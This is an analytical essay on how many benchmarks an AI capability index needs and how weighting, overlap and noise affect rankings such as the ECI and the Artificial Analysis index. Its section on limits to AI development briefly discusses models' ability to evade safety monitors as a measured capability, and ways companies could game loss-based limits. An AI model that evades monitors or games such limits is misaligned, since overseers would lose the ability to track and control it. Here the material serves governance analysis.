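How many terms an index needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Four or five strongly correlated terms are enough to rank models on one general ability, unless the models are very close. An index meant to cover a list of abilities needs at least one term for each. No number of terms is enough to establish how far apart two models are, because that distance depends on the scale.

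### Ranking models on one ability

The extra terms in a reflective index average out whatever is peculiar to each benchmark. Suppose $k$ benchmarks all correlate at $r$ because they measure the same ability. Once standardised, each has a variance of 1, of which $r$ comes from the ability and $1-r$ from everything else, such as noise and skills that only that benchmark tests. Averaging leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by $k$. The ability's share of the variance in the average is therefore

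$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, and the share is the reliability of the average. It is also the expected correlation between the index and a second index made from $k$ other benchmarks of the same kind.

| Terms ($k$) | Reliability, r = 0.79 | Reliability, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
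| 5 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The average correlation in *One Capability or Many?* is 0.79. At that level, five terms reach a reliability of 0.95, and seven more add only 0.03. But that correlation comes from a mix of older and newer models. If it falls to 0.5 among models released at about the same time, reaching a reliability of 0.95 takes 19 terms.

Epoch AI's rule that a model must have at least four scores looks reasonable by this standard. At the average correlation among its benchmarks, 0.73, four scores have a reliability of about 0.92. (The ECI is not a plain average, so this is only a rough guide.)

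Even with a reliability of 0.95, an average can't reliably rank two models of similar ability. The next table gives the chance that an average of benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 puts two models in the right order. It measures the gap between the models in standard deviations of the ability, and assumes that everything else affecting the scores is independent and normally distributed.

| True gap | 4 terms | 12 terms | Terms for a 95% chance |
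|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 88% | about 23 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 68% | about 144 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of independent terms needed to tell them apart. No existing index has close to 144 terms, so the order of the top two or three models is often close to random even when the ranking as a whole is sound.

The Open LLM Leaderboard shows the same contrast. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the most redundant of its six benchmarks, about 97% of model pairs stayed in the same order. But the top model dropped to fourth, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.

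They also tried smaller sets of benchmarks. The best four kept about 97% of pairs in the original order, and the worst four about 88%. The best four included both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which are nearly duplicates. Three benchmarks chosen for their independence kept only about 92%, and just five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. So overlap between the terms helps to reproduce a general ranking. But the original ranking also counts BBH and MMLU-Pro separately, so reproducing it doesn't prove that an index is right.

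The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the benchmarks correlate only because of the ability. If 0.10 of the 0.79 came from a shared question format instead, the ability would account for only 0.69/0.79, or 87%, of the variance in the average, even with an unlimited number of such benchmarks. This is a realistic worry, because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format rank models similarly. After the first four or five terms, adding a benchmark with a new format probably improves the index more than adding another with the old one.

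Many researchers report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which equals the Spearman-Brown figure when the terms are standardised and $r$ is their average correlation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites 0.7 as an acceptable level and notes that some researchers accept values as low as 0.6, while others require 0.75 or 0.80. Two AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 pass all of these thresholds.

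The OECD also warns that a high alpha does not show that the terms measure only one thing. For example, if six benchmarks measure one ability and six measure another, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and zero between the groups, alpha for all twelve is 0.87.

### Three terms to fit one ability, four to test it

Testing whether benchmarks share one ability requires at least four of them. In a one-factor model, each benchmark has a loading, and the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. The model is testable only if there are more correlations than loadings, and three benchmarks give only three of each.

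| Benchmarks | Correlations | Loadings | Correlations to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 | 54 |

Two benchmarks are too few because their correlation doesn't determine their loadings. If they correlate at 0.72, the loadings could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.96 and 0.75, or many other pairs.

With three, one can solve for the loadings. The share of the first benchmark's variance that comes from the factor is

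$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

For maths in the toy table, this is 0.89 × 0.92/0.92, the 89% given earlier.

But with three benchmarks, no correlations are left over to check whether a single factor is enough. Suppose two maths tests correlate at 0.8, two coding tests correlate at 0.8, and each maths test correlates at 0.5 with each coding test. If someone uses both maths tests but only one coding test, a single factor fits perfectly. It accounts for 80% of the variance in each maths test and 31% in the coding test, so the coding test looks like a poor measure of the same ability.

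Adding the second coding test makes the mistake detectable. If there were only one factor, the correlation between the maths tests times the correlation between the coding tests would equal the product of two maths–coding correlations. The first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.25, so one factor cannot explain all four tests.

Testing the assumption behind a reflective index therefore takes at least four terms, and four make a weak test because they leave only two correlations beyond those needed to fit the model. Twelve terms leave 54, so the data can contradict a wrong model in many more ways. That is a better reason to go beyond five terms than the small gain in reliability.

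Even a good fit doesn't prove that the indicators share a common cause. Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that a shared testing method, or direct effects of some indicators on others, can produce the same correlations. AI benchmark scores could also correlate because developers improve several abilities together.

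### Covering a list of abilities

No such formula exists for a formative index. *Index Construction with Formative Indicators*, a guide for marketing researchers by Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer, takes its main rule from the methodologists Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox. The rule is that a formative index must include every indicator, because "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". The items in a reflective scale, by contrast, are like a random sample of the possible ones.

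The correlations can't show what is missing. The index may be good whether they are high, low or even negative.

The list of abilities therefore has to come first. For country indices, the OECD similarly recommends defining the concept and its parts, and choosing indicators by what is desirable to measure rather than by what data are available.

An index that covers four abilities needs at least four terms, and one that covers Maimon and colleagues' eight skills needs at least eight. This is enough if people accept one benchmark as a fair stand-in for each ability. To also estimate each ability separately from the quirks of its benchmark, they need about three terms per ability, or about 12 and 24 in total, because with fewer than three they cannot work out how well each benchmark measures the ability.

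The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* gives the same minimum of three indicators per dimension and calls five to seven good practice. These are rules of thumb for indices that compare countries, and the guide does not derive them.

By this rule, the Artificial Analysis index falls short in coding and science, which have only two scores each. If the scores in each pair correlate at about 0.79, the median within Epoch AI's categories, their combined score has a reliability of 0.88. That is adequate for roughly comparing models' coding ability, but when the two tests disagree, it is hard to tell which one is inaccurate.

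How finely to divide the list is a matter of judgment that analysing the scores can't settle. "Technical skill" could be one ability, or three (maths, coding and science), or thirty. A company choosing a model to write software may want separate terms for repairing old code and designing new programs, while a school would be happy with one term for coding.

A formative index also needs a separate term for each ability it covers, even if the terms are not statistically independent. Suppose every current model is as good at medicine as it is at law. Adding a medical benchmark wouldn't change the ranking, but without one, nobody would notice if the next model had improved only in law.

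#### Dropping a term that doesn't fit

The two approaches conflict in the OECD's main worked example, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. The index has eight indicators, two in each of four groups: creation of technology (patents and royalties), spread of recent innovations (internet access and exports of high- and medium-technology goods), spread of older innovations, and human skills.

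The eight indicators have an average correlation of only 0.23 across 23 countries, and their Cronbach's alpha is 0.70. Exports correlate at −0.11 with the total of the other indicators, and dropping exports would raise alpha to 0.77.

If the index is treated as a measure of one underlying quantity, technological achievement, exports don't belong in it. But if the index is formative, dropping exports would narrow what it measures, because internet access would be the only remaining indicator of how far recent innovations have spread.

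Statistics can help shorten a formative list if there is an outside measure to check it against. Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer surveyed 173 managers and started with ten indicators of the resources that firms devote to forecasting their export sales. They dropped one indicator because it did not correlate with the managers' overall judgment of those resources. Of the rest, they kept only the four that helped explain how difficult and costly the forecasting was. The guide warns that removing indicators this way can change what the index measures. For an AI index, the outside measure could be success in a particular kind of job, but the shortened list would then be suitable only for that kind of job.

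*The fallacy of formative measurement* (2011) rejects the whole approach, arguing that it relies on ideas about concepts, measures and causes that are hard to defend. One can accept this criticism and still publish a weighted total, as long as one describes it as a total. Kruasom similarly argues that a formula can define a composite score exactly without showing that the score has any particular meaning, and that changing the terms or the weights changes whatever meaning it had. By that standard, versions 4 and 5 of the Artificial Analysis index are different measures.

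### What an average reveals about each ability

Broad coverage has a cost. The less the terms have in common, the less one can infer about any of them from their average.

Take $k$ standardised terms with equal weights, and let every pair correlate at $r$. The variance of their average is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$. The covariance of the average with any one term is the same, because the term contributes $1/k$ through its own place in the average and $r/k$ through each of the other $k-1$ terms. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviation of the average gives the correlation between the index and the term:

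$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

| Terms ($k$) | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The average of four unrelated terms correlates at 0.5 with each of them, so it accounts for only a quarter of the variance in each. With nine unrelated terms, it accounts for a ninth. A buyer who knew a model's average would still know little about its score on any one term.

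The toy table is a milder case. If we standardise its four columns and weight them equally, the average correlates at 0.90 to 0.93 with maths, coding and science, but at only 0.31 with abstention. The average is therefore a poor guide to abstention, even though abstention has a quarter of the weight.

For two terms, the formula becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

Sha and Zhao proved that this is a ceiling. Other positive weights can bring the index closer to one term only by moving it further from the other. For MATH and MuSR, which had a correlation of −0.64 among the 188 models, the ceiling is 0.42. On the full leaderboard, where their correlation was about +0.5, it is 0.87. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, it is 0.99 because the two benchmarks are near-duplicates.

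A similar limit applies to larger batteries. If the average correlation between the terms is $r$, no weighting can raise the index's average correlation with them above the value in the formula for $k$ terms.

The top-ranked model can therefore be far from the top on individual abilities. The model that led the Open LLM Leaderboard under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH.

The European Commission suggests checking each indicator's correlation with the finished index. An indicator above 0.95 dominates the index, and one between −0.3 and 0.3 is under-represented. If an index gives equal weight to twelve or more uncorrelated terms, each term's correlation with the index is below 0.3, so every term is under-represented. Twelve equally weighted terms that correlate with each other at 0.79 would pass, because each would correlate with the index at 0.90.

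A stricter standard requires the index to account for at least half the variance in each term. Four terms meet it if they correlate with each other at 0.33 or more, and twelve if they correlate at 0.45 or more. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of terms meets it. The average is then a fair guide to every term, though it can leave up to half the variance in each unexplained.

An index of unrelated abilities can still be useful as a total, like a cost-of-living index. But anyone interested in a particular ability needs the score for that ability, and publishing those separate scores matters more as the index gets broader.

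### Distances between models

Lewis argues in the essay *General capability* (August 2026) that current measures put models in roughly the right order but do not give trustworthy distances between them. Epoch AI's rates of progress, in points per year, depend on those distances, as does a buyer's calculation of whether three extra points are worth eight times the price.

To rank models, it is enough that better models tend to score higher. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which one unit always stands for the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis notes that someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

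In the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines the distances between models. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve puts each model one unit ahead of the one before. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the models would be in the same order, but the first gap would be about 1.5 times the second (23 points compared with 15).

The scores do not show which shape is right. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both the curve and a straight line with cut-offs at each end, and that the two fit almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.864 and 0.868.

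Lewis considers this a fairly small problem because the choice hardly affects the overall picture of progress. Models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of scores. Since ranks contain no information about the distances between models, this similarity also means that a smooth rise in scores is not evidence that the distances are right.

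A bigger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers write new tests to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, a steady rate of improvement could look like an acceleration. The ECI's equation is meant to correct for this by estimating a slope for each benchmark, but this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Lewis argues that without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

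Lewis looked for signs of this in the ECI data and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when developers were also releasing many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the benchmarks.

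Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", which seems right. The slopes would also be steeper if the newer benchmarks really were sharper and the equation was correcting for them properly. The finding is a reason to doubt the size of the acceleration, but it does not show that there was none.

Agreement with another measure helps only if that measure doesn't have the same fault. The time horizon also rose faster from 2024, but Lewis suspects a similar cause. The easiest tasks in the time horizon are short single steps, and most of the others are longer jobs that probably separate models more sharply. Steady improvement would therefore look like acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

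The time horizon also shows that a familiar unit doesn't guarantee meaningful differences between scores. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 719-minute tasks. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that the time horizon is not proportional to capability.

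Adding more terms would not remove these problems. Forty benchmarks from the same few years could all be sharper than their predecessors, and averaging them would preserve the distortion. Lewis writes that using only benchmarks with equal slopes would produce a consistent unit, but that it would be a unit of success on benchmark questions, which need not be proportional to the underlying ability.

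*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) makes both kinds of claim. It compares the models tested in 12,668 academic papers with the best model available at the time of each test, and finds that the median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points behind. The claim that most papers test models well below the best is about order, so Lewis's argument doesn't affect it. The paper also describes the typical gap as about 1.3 times the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That ratio and the estimate that the typical gap grows by about 4 points a year are only as reliable as the ECI's scale.

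One way to check such a claim is to repeat the calculation on another reasonable scale. If one gap is larger than another on the S-shaped curve, on a straight line and in ranks, the comparison probably doesn't depend on the choice of scale, although a ratio such as 1.3 will usually change with the scale.

Another way is to use a unit that matters in its own right. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, since what customers will pay for an upgrade at least directly measures its value to them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones instead of combining them into a number, and comparing sample outputs from two models side by side to show how much better one is.

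### The minimum for each claim

The numbers of terms in this table assume an average correlation of 0.79 unless it gives another.

| Claim | Minimum | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The models rank in roughly this order on one general ability | About 5 terms, or 19 if they correlate at 0.5 | Reliability of 0.95 among models like those in the ranking |
| One of two close models is better | About 23 terms for a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, 144 for a tenth | The order stays the same when any one term is left out |
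| The terms share a single ability | 4 terms | A one-factor model fits, and the terms use different formats |
| The index covers a list of abilities | 1 term per ability, or about 3 to estimate each ability separately | Every ability on a list written beforehand has its own term |
| A high total means a high score on each ability | No minimum; adding unrelated terms makes the claim weaker | The index correlates at 0.71 or more with every term |
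| One gap between models is twice as large as another | No number of terms is enough | The ratio holds on other reasonable scales or in an outside unit such as money |

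## Can weighting, or another way of combining terms, make up for overlap?

Better weights can restore the influence of a term that several overlapping terms have outweighed, but they cannot add information that no term contains. Some other rules, such as counting only the lowest score, are less sensitive to overlap than an average but more sensitive to noise.

### Weight and influence

Suppose an index gives four standardised benchmarks a weight of 25% each. Three of them correlate with each other at 0.95, and the fourth is uncorrelated with the rest. The variance of the four scores' sum is the total of all 16 entries in the correlation matrix, which is 9.7. The fourth benchmark contributes only its own variance of 1, or about 10% of the total. Each of the others contributes 1 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 2.9, or about 30%.

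One can restore the fourth benchmark's influence by treating the first three as one group that shares half the weight and giving the fourth the other half. The fourth then supplies 51% of the variance, and the index correlates at about 0.7 with each of the four benchmarks. A weight of 36% is enough for the fourth to supply 25% of the variance, which matches its original weight.

A benchmark's influence on an index also depends on how widely its scores vary. If two uncorrelated benchmarks each have half the weight, but one has a standard deviation of 20 points and the other 5, the first accounts for 94% of the index's variance. The way scores are scaled can therefore act as a weight. Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings by 2,000 and gives the benchmark a weight of 15%, so a lead of 300 Elo becomes 15 percentage points on the benchmark, or 2.25 points on the index. Dividing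 by 1,000 would have doubled that lead without changing the official weight.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, measured a term's importance by the share of the index's variance that it can account for on its own. If the term and the index have a linear relationship, this share is their squared correlation. They examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that importance often differed greatly from the stated weights. In many cases, the correlations between terms meant that no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance.

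Suppose, for example, that science correlates at 0.8 with both maths and coding, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. An index that weights maths and coding equally and gives science no weight correlates at 0.84 with each of maths and coding, but at 0.96 with science. By this measure, science is the most important of the three even though its weight is zero. The only way to make all three equally important is to give science a negative weight as large as the positive weight on maths, so a model would lose points for improving at science.

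Statistical weights don't necessarily help either. Some indices take their weights from the first principal component, which in the example with four benchmarks gives equal weight to the three overlapping benchmarks and none to the fourth. This suits a reflective index, but in a formative one it would remove the one benchmark that the others can't replace.

### Groups by topic and groups by correlation

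Overlap distorts an index's weights only when some components overlap more than others. For example, the four categories of the Artificial Analysis index have equal weights. If their scores have the same spread and every pair of categories has the same correlation, each category accounts for a quarter of the index's variance, however high that correlation is.

The distortion is small when correlations are only moderately uneven. If three categories correlate with each other at 0.8, and each correlates with the fourth at 0.5, the fourth still supplies 21% of the index's variance, compared with 11% if it were unrelated to the others. The 21% case is probably closer to the truth, since even benchmarks on different subjects correlate strongly in most data.

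A single term's influence could fall much further below its weight. AA-Omniscience's score for not making up answers has a weight of 5%. Nobody has published its correlations with the rest of the current index. But if it were unrelated to the other nine terms, those nine correlated with one another at 0.79, and all ten had equal spreads, it would account for about 0.3% of the index's variance.

The categories also don't seem to match the groups researchers find in the scores. Tests of long tasks with tools formed one factor in *One Capability or Many?*, but they make up all or part of three categories here. The science category combines one such test, Terminal-Bench-Science, with CritPt, an earlier version of which was almost the only test in its factor. Sha and Zhao found similar mismatches within single benchmarks. For example, function-calling tasks in different programming languages were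 put in separate categories, though their scores correlate at 0.84. They conclude that varying the structure of tasks makes a benchmark broader, but varying the topic does not.

Weighting by correlation groups instead would make the index more sensitive to noise in some benchmarks. If CritPt were one of three groups with equal weight, its share of the index would rise from 10% to 33%. Sampling error on its 40 problems could then move a model's total by about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 now. A benchmark can be unrelated to the others because it measures a rare skill or because it measures badly, and extra weight increases the effect of both the skill and the noise on the total.

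### How much the choice of weights matters

When Sha and Zhao gave random weights to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model that ranks first under equal weights lost first place 38% of the time. A leaderboard could publish that figure next to its ranking to show how much the winner's position depends on the choice of weights.

The rest of a ranking usually changes less. If $k$ standardised terms all correlate at $r$, an index with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 has the following correlation with an equally weighted one:

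$$\sqrt{\frac{r+(1-r)/k}{r+(1-r)\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The squared weights of the ten terms in the Artificial Analysis index add up to 0.115, compared with 0.1 for equal weights. If the terms correlate with one another at 0.79, the official index and an equally weighted one would correlate at 0.998. If the terms correlate at only 0.5, the two indexes would still correlate at 0.993.

Replacing the benchmarks would change the ranking much more than reweighting them, assuming all the benchmarks correlate equally. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two equally weighted indices made from different sets of ten benchmarks of the same kind would correlate at 0.97 if the benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.79, and at 0.91 if they correlated at 0.5. But if one term is unlike the others, the index changes substantially with the weight on that term.

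Reweighting can also change the effective number of terms, within limits. The four benchmarks at the start of this section have a participation ratio of 1.7. If we scale down the three that overlap until their shared component has the same variance as the fourth, the ratio rises to about 2.1. This is an improvement because the two abilities now count equally.

The count can even reach 4 if one replaces the benchmarks with their four principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. But two of those components contain only the small differences between three nearly identical tests, and each accounted for 1.25% of the original variance. If the tests' reliability is about 0.95, those differences are nearly all noise, and rescaling raises the count by amplifying that noise.

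No set of weights or other formula can separate two models that have the same score on every term, even if one is much better at something no term tests, such as persuading people.

### Why near-duplicates affect the ECI

The ECI has no official weights, which might suggest that overlap does it no harm. But Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities $C_m$, difficulties $D_b$ and slopes $\alpha_b$ that minimise the total squared error over all the filled cells of the score matrix:

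$$\sum_{(m,b)}\Big(\text{score}(m,b)-\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)\Big)^2$$

The fit includes a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The scale also has to be fixed, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. The fit therefore sets the slope of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

Every score counts once in this sum, so two near-copies of a benchmark count twice. Suppose a model scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, and both have a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The best fit is a capability of 0, halfway between the two. Adding copies of the first benchmark, on which the model also scores 73%, moves the estimate towards 1, the capability that the first benchmark would give on its own:

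| Copies of the first benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.80 |

The leading models gained 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, so the second copy adds the equivalent of nearly seven months of progress. The effect on a real model would usually be smaller, because the models in their data average about seven scores each.

A benchmark's influence on a model's estimate also depends on its curve and, near the best fit, is proportional to the square of the curve's steepness at that point. Doubling the slope quadruples the influence of a score near 50%. A score of 97%, where the curve is nearly flat, has less than 2% of the influence of a score of 50%. Epoch AI can therefore keep saturated benchmarks without distorting the estimates for new models.

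Overlap has a second effect through the slopes, which are estimated from the same scores as the capabilities. If most benchmarks in the matrix measure technical skill, the capability scale will follow technical skill, and a benchmark unrelated to that skill will get a slope close to zero, so its scores will have almost no influence on any model's estimate. In this respect the ECI resembles a first principal component. It treats a benchmark that doesn't fit the scale as a poor measure of capability rather than as a measure of a separate ability.

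One simple correction would divide each score's contribution to the sum by the number of near-copies. In the example, counting each of the two copies as half a score brings the estimate back to 0. Epoch AI does something similar for the old and new versions of FrontierMath, but it has no general rule for benchmarks that merely correlate.

Missing scores create another kind of uneven weighting. Most of the matrix is empty, so one model's estimate may rest mostly on coding tests and another's on maths. The estimates are all on the same scale, but their implicit weights differ between models.

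### Averages, geometric means and lowest scores

With an average, strength in one area can make up for any weakness in another. A geometric mean limits this. For four terms, one multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, so a very low score pulls the result down sharply. A minimum rule goes further and counts only the lowest score. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Abstention | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
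|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 | 10 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 67.5 | 63 | 30 |
| R | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

P has the highest average, although it guesses on nine out of ten of the questions it can't answer. The other two rules reverse the order. R is the best choice for someone who needs a model to be at least adequate at everything, but the average doesn't show this.

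Overlap still affects the geometric mean. If we merge the three technical columns and give abstention half of the total weight, P's geometric mean falls from 52 to 30. The minimum is the only one of the three rules that duplicates don't affect. It gives P a score of 10 either way, because an exact copy of a column can't change the lowest value.

Both alternatives are sensitive to noise. Suppose P's true abstention score is 10 but the test could easily give 5 or 15. The average would range from 68.75 to 71.25, while the geometric mean would range from 44 to 58. A single score of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, which is a problem for very hard benchmarks on which most models solve nothing. The geometric mean can't be used with standardised scores either, since about half of those are negative.

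The minimum rule penalises a model for taking more tests. If R's true score is 65 on every test and each result has an independent standard error of 5, the lowest of four results will average about 60 and the lowest of twelve about 57. Tests also differ in difficulty, so the hardest one could determine every model's score.

A buyer can avoid combining scores by setting a separate threshold for each one. For example, they could require at least 60 in coding and 50 in abstention, then choose the cheapest model that passes both. This works well when the buyer knows what the job requires. However, it doesn't produce a ranking, and it treats a model that misses a threshold by one point the same as one that misses it by forty.

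### Limits on AI development

While a buyer wants to avoid weaknesses that an AI system's strengths may hide, a limit on AI development has to cover any system with a dangerous strength, even when weaknesses in other areas hide it.

Suppose developers agreed to stop when the average of four measures reached 60, and a model scored 90 at evading safety monitors and 45 on each of the other three. Its average would be 56.25, so development could continue. Adding two overlapping tests of general ability, on which the model also scored 45, would lower the average to 52.5, even though the model would be just as good at evading monitors. A separate limit of 70 on each measure would stop development in both cases.

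The proposals that AI companies are now discussing are mostly separate measures. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases the first on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text). Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. Pachocki chose it on the reasoning that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, which proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

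The first difficulty is comparing companies, because loss is usually an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 200 tokens has a loss of 3.5 per token and the one that splits it into 250 has 2.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, and the proposal's defenders replied that such adjustments are easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that differences in training data also affect the scores. A shared test set would reduce that effect but probably not eliminate it.

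Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has a deeper objection. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the three drawbacks he listed. First, pretraining loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Second, developers could worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

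*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Kaplan cites an OpenAI model that would have hit a loss limit before a more capable model. Kaplan also proposes tracking capability after all training, with an index such as the ECI; models' ability to evade safety monitors; and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

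Faisal's article overstates the disagreement by presenting this as a rejection of OpenAI's plan. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says a complete system of limits would need to make up for its drawbacks, while Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements. They differ mainly on which other measurements to use and how much to rely on loss.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied to Pachocki two days before Kaplan did. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing down.

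Their clearest example of cheating is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. Auditors would easily notice this, but subtler tricks, such as changing how the company divides text into tokens or what it trains the model to predict, might be hard to tell from ordinary research.

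How much a company could gain from such cheating depends on how the limits are combined. With an equally weighted total, a company that made its text-prediction score look 20 points worse could let its model become 20 points better at evading monitors without changing the total. If crossing any single limit requires a stop, cheating on one measure doesn't loosen the limits on the others. A rule that requires a stop only when a model has crossed every limit would be the weakest, because a company could avoid a stop by cheating on just one measure.

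Stopping when any single measure crosses its limit causes more false alarms. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of crossing its limit by error, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Overlap lowers this chance because errors that occur together trigger fewer separate alarms. Repeating a test before acting on it would lower it further. Some false alarms seem acceptable for a limit that guards against serious harm, but companies would have to agree to them in advance.

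Some objections concern what happens while a limit is in force, and no combination of measures would remove them. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit progress on training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on computing power, or delays before companies use new models. Faisal reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research.

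Pachocki's best argument for including loss is that it might give some warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, since it doesn't depend on choosing the right skills to test. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, and says "we may not be testing for them today". An index of existing tests could miss them however its tests are weighted. Falling loss would give no warning, though, of abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

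## How can one tell whether a new benchmark adds an independent term?

A new benchmark adds an independent term if it separates models in a repeatable way that the existing benchmarks can't predict. A low correlation with them is not enough, because a test that measures badly also has low correlations.

### Noise looks like independence

Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. If two benchmarks have reliabilities of $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ and independent errors, a true correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$ between them shrinks to

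$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Suppose a new test measures exactly the same ability as an existing benchmark, so the true correlation is 1. If the existing benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the new test only 0.5, their scores correlate at √0.45, or 0.67. Sha and Zhao recommend admitting a benchmark if its highest correlation with any existing one is below 0.7, so this test would pass even though it measures nothing new.

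A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a small test. With 40 questions, the standard error of a score can be as large as 8 points. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 8 points, half the variance in observed scores is noise.

Noise raises the participation ratio too. Four benchmarks that measure one ability and correlate with each other at 0.9 have a ratio of 1.17. The table shows how adding a fifth column changes that ratio.

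| Fifth column | Correlation with the other four | Participation ratio of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, reliability 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Same ability, reliability 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.36 |
| Random numbers | 0 | 1.70 |

By this count, the random numbers are the best addition.

Noise may explain some published differences between benchmarks. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports that the competition test AIME 2024 agrees only moderately with other maths benchmarks, and attributes this to the test's unusual difficulty. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so noise is also a plausible explanation.

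### Split halves and repeated runs

To estimate a benchmark's reliability, one can split its questions at random into two halves, score every model on both, and correlate the scores. Each half is noisier than the whole test, so the correlation $r$ understates the whole test's reliability, which the Spearman-Brown formula estimates as $2r/(1+r)$.

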